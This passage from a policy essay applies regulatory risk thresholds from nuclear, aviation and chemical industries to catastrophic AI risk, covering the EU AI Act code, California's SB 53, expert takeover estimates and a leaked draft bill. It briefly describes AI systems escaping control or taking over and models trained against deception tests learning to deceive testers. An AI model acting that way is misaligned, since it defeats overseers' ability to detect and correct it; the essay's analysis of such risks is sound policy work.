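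Practice better supports the more modest view defended in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*. On this view, some tiny probabilities can be treated as zero because the evidence is too coarse to tell them apart from zero. EPA reasoned in much the same way when it refused to lower the Yucca Mountain cutoff to probabilities for which the rocks could hold no evidence. The German court's demand for a comprehensible mechanism is similar.

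This view gives people a reason to dismiss the mugger, who has offered no evidence, and to take a well-understood one-in-a-billion danger seriously if it threatens billions of people. That danger would also count under Monton's threshold, but not under a threshold of one in a million. However, a risk can be large even when the evidence for it is poor, so an agency that sets a danger aside for this reason should keep looking for better evidence.

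None of this proves Monton wrong about probabilities below one in two quadrillion. Agencies almost never have to decide about such cases, so their practice is little evidence of how to treat them. Anyone who wants to ignore a tiny chance of a vast harm has to defend that choice directly, and explain why the answer should change when the risk is divided differently or the safer paint costs a penny more.

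## What does this practice imply for regulating catastrophic AI risk?

By the standards of other industries, the probabilities that some experts give for an AI catastrophe are far too high to ignore, and too high to accept without good evidence that the experts are wrong. The main AI laws and company policies require precautions once a model can do certain dangerous things, but they don't yet specify what probability of catastrophe is low enough to ignore or accept.

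### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might prohibit releasing a model if doing so would raise the yearly chance of a terrorist attack that kills 1,000 people by more than one in 10,000. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. Once a model reaches it, the developer has to add safeguards or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better in principle, because they concern the harm itself, but that capabilities are much easier to measure. It recommends using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

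Here is how that could work, with invented numbers. A developer decides to accept at most ten expected deaths a year from biological attacks that its model makes possible. It assumes that five groups a year will try to make a weapon with the model's help, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people on average. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most

10 ÷ (5 × 10,000) = 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

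If safeguards stop 99 of every 100 groups from getting any help, the developer can release a model whose unrestricted help would raise the chance of success by 2%. The capability threshold is the test result that indicates a model could give that much help.

The inputs to this calculation are hard to estimate. Measuring an increase of one in 5,000 directly would require thousands of volunteers trying to make a weapon. Assessors instead have to break the attack into steps, such as getting the ingredients and releasing the finished weapon, and estimate the model's effect on each. Without this analysis, they can infer little about risk from a capability score. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats such scores as inputs to a risk estimate, which also depends on how attackers behave and which targets they choose.

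The EU's AI Act adds a cruder test, based on computing power. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and developers of smaller models generally escape the extra duties. This is the closest thing in AI law to a de minimis cutoff. It is easy to check, but it could become too low or too high as AI develops. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that the extra duties would apply to five to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the cutoff within a few years. More efficient training could also allow a dangerous model to stay below it.

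### What the current rules say about probability

Developers can choose to follow the EU code, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, to comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may use words such as "unlikely" or "moderate". They must also define tiers of risk based on what their models can do, explain why those tiers keep the overall risk acceptable, and allow a safety margin in case tests are faulty or people get around safeguards. A developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

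Developers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must decide in advance, so they can't loosen the criteria when a launch is due. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

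California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for the probability of such an incident, and each developer sets its own capability thresholds.

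Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's May 2025 version required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. xAI's August 2025 version did set a kind of probability, allowing the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, but this measures how often a safeguard fails rather than how often people are harmed. In December 2025 the former ExxonMobil engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

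### Borrowing a number for extinction

One way to fill the gap is to take a number from another industry. The table does this for an AI disaster that kills all eight billion people on Earth. It uses Britain's two levels for individual risk, and extends the British and Dutch lines for accidents with many deaths (the F-N curves).

| Criterion | Highest yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
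|---|---|---|
| British limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British F-N line, 0.01 ÷ N | About 1 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Dutch F-N guideline, 0.001 ÷ N² | About 10^−23 | About 10^−13 |

The last two rows are not credible as standards. HSE based its line on one decision about accidents that might kill 50 people, and extinction would kill 160 million times as many. When the line is extended that far, the limit depends almost entirely on its slope. The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 100 at ten deaths but by a factor of 80 billion at eight billion deaths, and nobody chose either slope with extinction in mind.

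Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable, even for ordinary disasters. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

F-N curves also describe accidents that can happen more than once. A country with hundreds of chemical plants can compare predicted accidents with real ones and tighten its rules after a bad year, but nobody would be left to do this after human extinction. The lines don't count people who might have lived later, which suggests that they are too lenient. But they are also impossibly strict, since even the British line would require the risk from AI to be about 800 times smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. No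 developer could show that it met either limit, because any safety argument is far more likely than one in a trillion to contain a serious mistake.

The individual criteria transfer better because they need no extrapolation. If a disaster would kill everybody, each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. It would be strange to let an AI company impose a larger risk on everyone in the world than the one in 10,000 a year that a British chemical plant may impose on its neighbours, who at least benefit from the jobs it provides. That figure is therefore a reasonable ceiling for any standard, but it is probably much too high to be the standard itself, since it allows 800,000 expected deaths a year.

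### How far current estimates exceed it

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview the following week, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

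Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. A takeover need not cause extinction, though he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if it killed just one person in 1,000, a 10% chance of takeover would bring the average person's risk of death to the British ceiling of one in 10,000.

Other estimates are lower but still high by regulatory standards. MIRI cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median probability of human extinction from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. If 5% is the total for a century, the yearly risk is about one in 2,000, or five times the British ceiling.

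These figures are degrees of belief, with no observed frequency behind them, and someone who finds the arguments weak can reasonably choose a much smaller number. But the number has to be very much smaller to count as de minimis. Suppose a sceptic gives Christiano's 10% only a 1% chance of being right and thinks the risk is otherwise zero. The sceptic's estimate is then one in 1,000 for the year, which is 1,000 times the usual de minimis level of one in a million.

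This argument would justify too much if it applied to any alarming claim. The German court in the collider case avoided that problem by requiring a coherent account of the disaster. People who build AI systems have explained in some detail how they might lose control of them. Their explanations make the danger hard to dismiss as invented, though they don't make a takeover likely.

A supporter of rapid development could accept the estimates and still argue that the risk is worth taking. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. Suppose it would prevent a tenth of them, so that a year's delay costs six million lives. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

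6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points.

If the risk is 10%, a year of safety work has to remove only a small part of it to justify the delay. If the total risk is 0.01%, even eliminating it could not justify a year's delay. People with the same values can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the probability.

Arthur Compton set a personal limit on this kind of risk during the Manhattan Project, when some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to MIRI, he decided to leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. His colleagues understood the physics well enough to calculate that chance. The main difficulty with asking AI developers to meet a numerical limit is that they have no comparable theory.

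### For and against a numerical limit

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a discussion among AI developers, officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries at a summit in 2025. Some participants doubted that aviation's one-in-a-billion approach could work for AI, because the systems are new, keep changing, have many uses and have little accident data. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

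That reply is only partly convincing. Early nuclear engineers had no record of meltdowns, but they could test pumps and valves and combine the failure rates. An AI model has no comparable parts to test. Touzet and colleagues explain that its behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers adjusted during training, and that developers have no blueprint showing what each one does.

Past failure rates are a poor guide to future ones when adversaries are involved. A valve that fails once in 1,000 uses will probably keep failing at about that rate. But if a model's safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, someone can find the attempt that works and publish it, and the safeguards may then fail nearly every time.

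The model can also undermine the tests. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, like a flat spare tyre. MIRI warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may also make it better at deceiving the testers, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. A falling failure rate would then look like an improvement even though the deception had only become harder to detect.

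Rapid change also makes AI risk hard to estimate. Airliners of one type fly for decades and build up a safety record, whereas a new AI model may replace the old one within months. The EU code calls for developers to reassess their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if their methods change materially, but an estimate can be out of date before anyone has checked it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus, and that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management. A regulator who adopted a numerical risk limit today would have no agreed method for checking whether a company had met it.

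Participants in the OECD discussion pointed out that a precise figure can also hide how much guesswork and moral judgement went into it. Companies would have a strong incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could verify the estimates, require outside assessors, or have different assessors estimate each step of a disaster without seeing the total.

Even so, the alternative to an explicit limit is usually an implicit one that a company chooses in private. A number set in advance makes it harder for a company that has just spent billions on a model to decide that the risk is acceptable. An explicit limit also helps developers treat different dangers consistently. Without a common limit, a developer may unknowingly accept 100 times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons because different teams wrote the two capability thresholds.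 And because a risk limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can replace old ones as better ones appear.

Regulators would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each company or to all of them together, since ten companies that each pose a risk of one in 10,000 a year can together pose a risk of one in 1,000. Measuring only the risk that each model adds can be even worse, because every company can argue that its model adds nothing to what competitors already offer. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A limit on the total risk would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among the companies, as COSPAR once did for missions to other planets.

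Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probability estimates with firm rules about what must never happen. Aviation rules, for example, require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. They would like the same for AI, but think that firm guarantees will require new kinds of models whose safety developers can prove. In the meantime, they suggest that developers analyse possible disasters, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with a limit set by policymakers.

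Most objections to a numerical risk threshold concern its use to certify a model as safe. Today's methods are too crude for that, but they may be good enough to show that a risk is intolerable. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100, a developer who calculates a risk of one in 50,000 hasn't shown that the true risk is below one in 10,000. With the same margin of error, an estimate of 10% still implies a risk of at least one in 1,000.

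### Who has to prove what

Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, governments commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet the standard. A draft US bill would put the burden of proof on the government instead. Anthropic had been circulating the draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without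 deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

| Case | Who carries the burden | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| New airliner | The manufacturer | Each catastrophic failure is rarer than 1 in a billion per flight hour |
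| US workplace chemical | The government | A significant risk is more likely than not |
| Draft AI bill | The government | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe |
| November 2026 lawsuit | The groups suing | The companies' conduct breaks California's business law |

HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is one in 5,000 a year. A judge would be very unlikely to call such a risk imminent. Even a 10% chance of disaster within a year might not count, because "imminent" normally describes something that is about to happen. By the time a disaster is about to happen, it may be too late to stop a model that has escaped its developer's control.

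Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026. Hashim writes that Anthropic's draft, unlike that bill, has no standards or licences for the evaluators who check AI companies. Anthropic's draft would also prevent the Commerce Department from ever defining what counts as a safe model, and would override state laws such as SB 53. Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by the company's head of federal affairs that the draft leaves out some things the company would like to see in law.

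There is a reasonable argument for involving a court, since an administration could block models from companies it dislikes. But judges can review an agency's decision without requiring the agency to prove an imminent catastrophe before it acts. Nuclear regulators in the United States and Germany grant or refuse licences under safety standards, and companies and neighbours can then challenge those decisions in court.

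*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that nonprofits including Public Citizen, which brought the 1987 case about carcinogenic dyes, sued five AI developers in San Francisco on 12 November. The nonprofits don't want to wait for Congress, so they are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. They cite statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

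Those warnings give the groups evidence that the woman who challenged the collider lacked, because CERN's physicists insisted that their machine was safe. The groups still face obstacles unrelated to the size of the risk. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm is a future catastrophe. The judge may also decide that halting an industry is a job for legislators. The court could therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether the risk is tolerable, much as the judge in Hawaii dismissed the collider suit.
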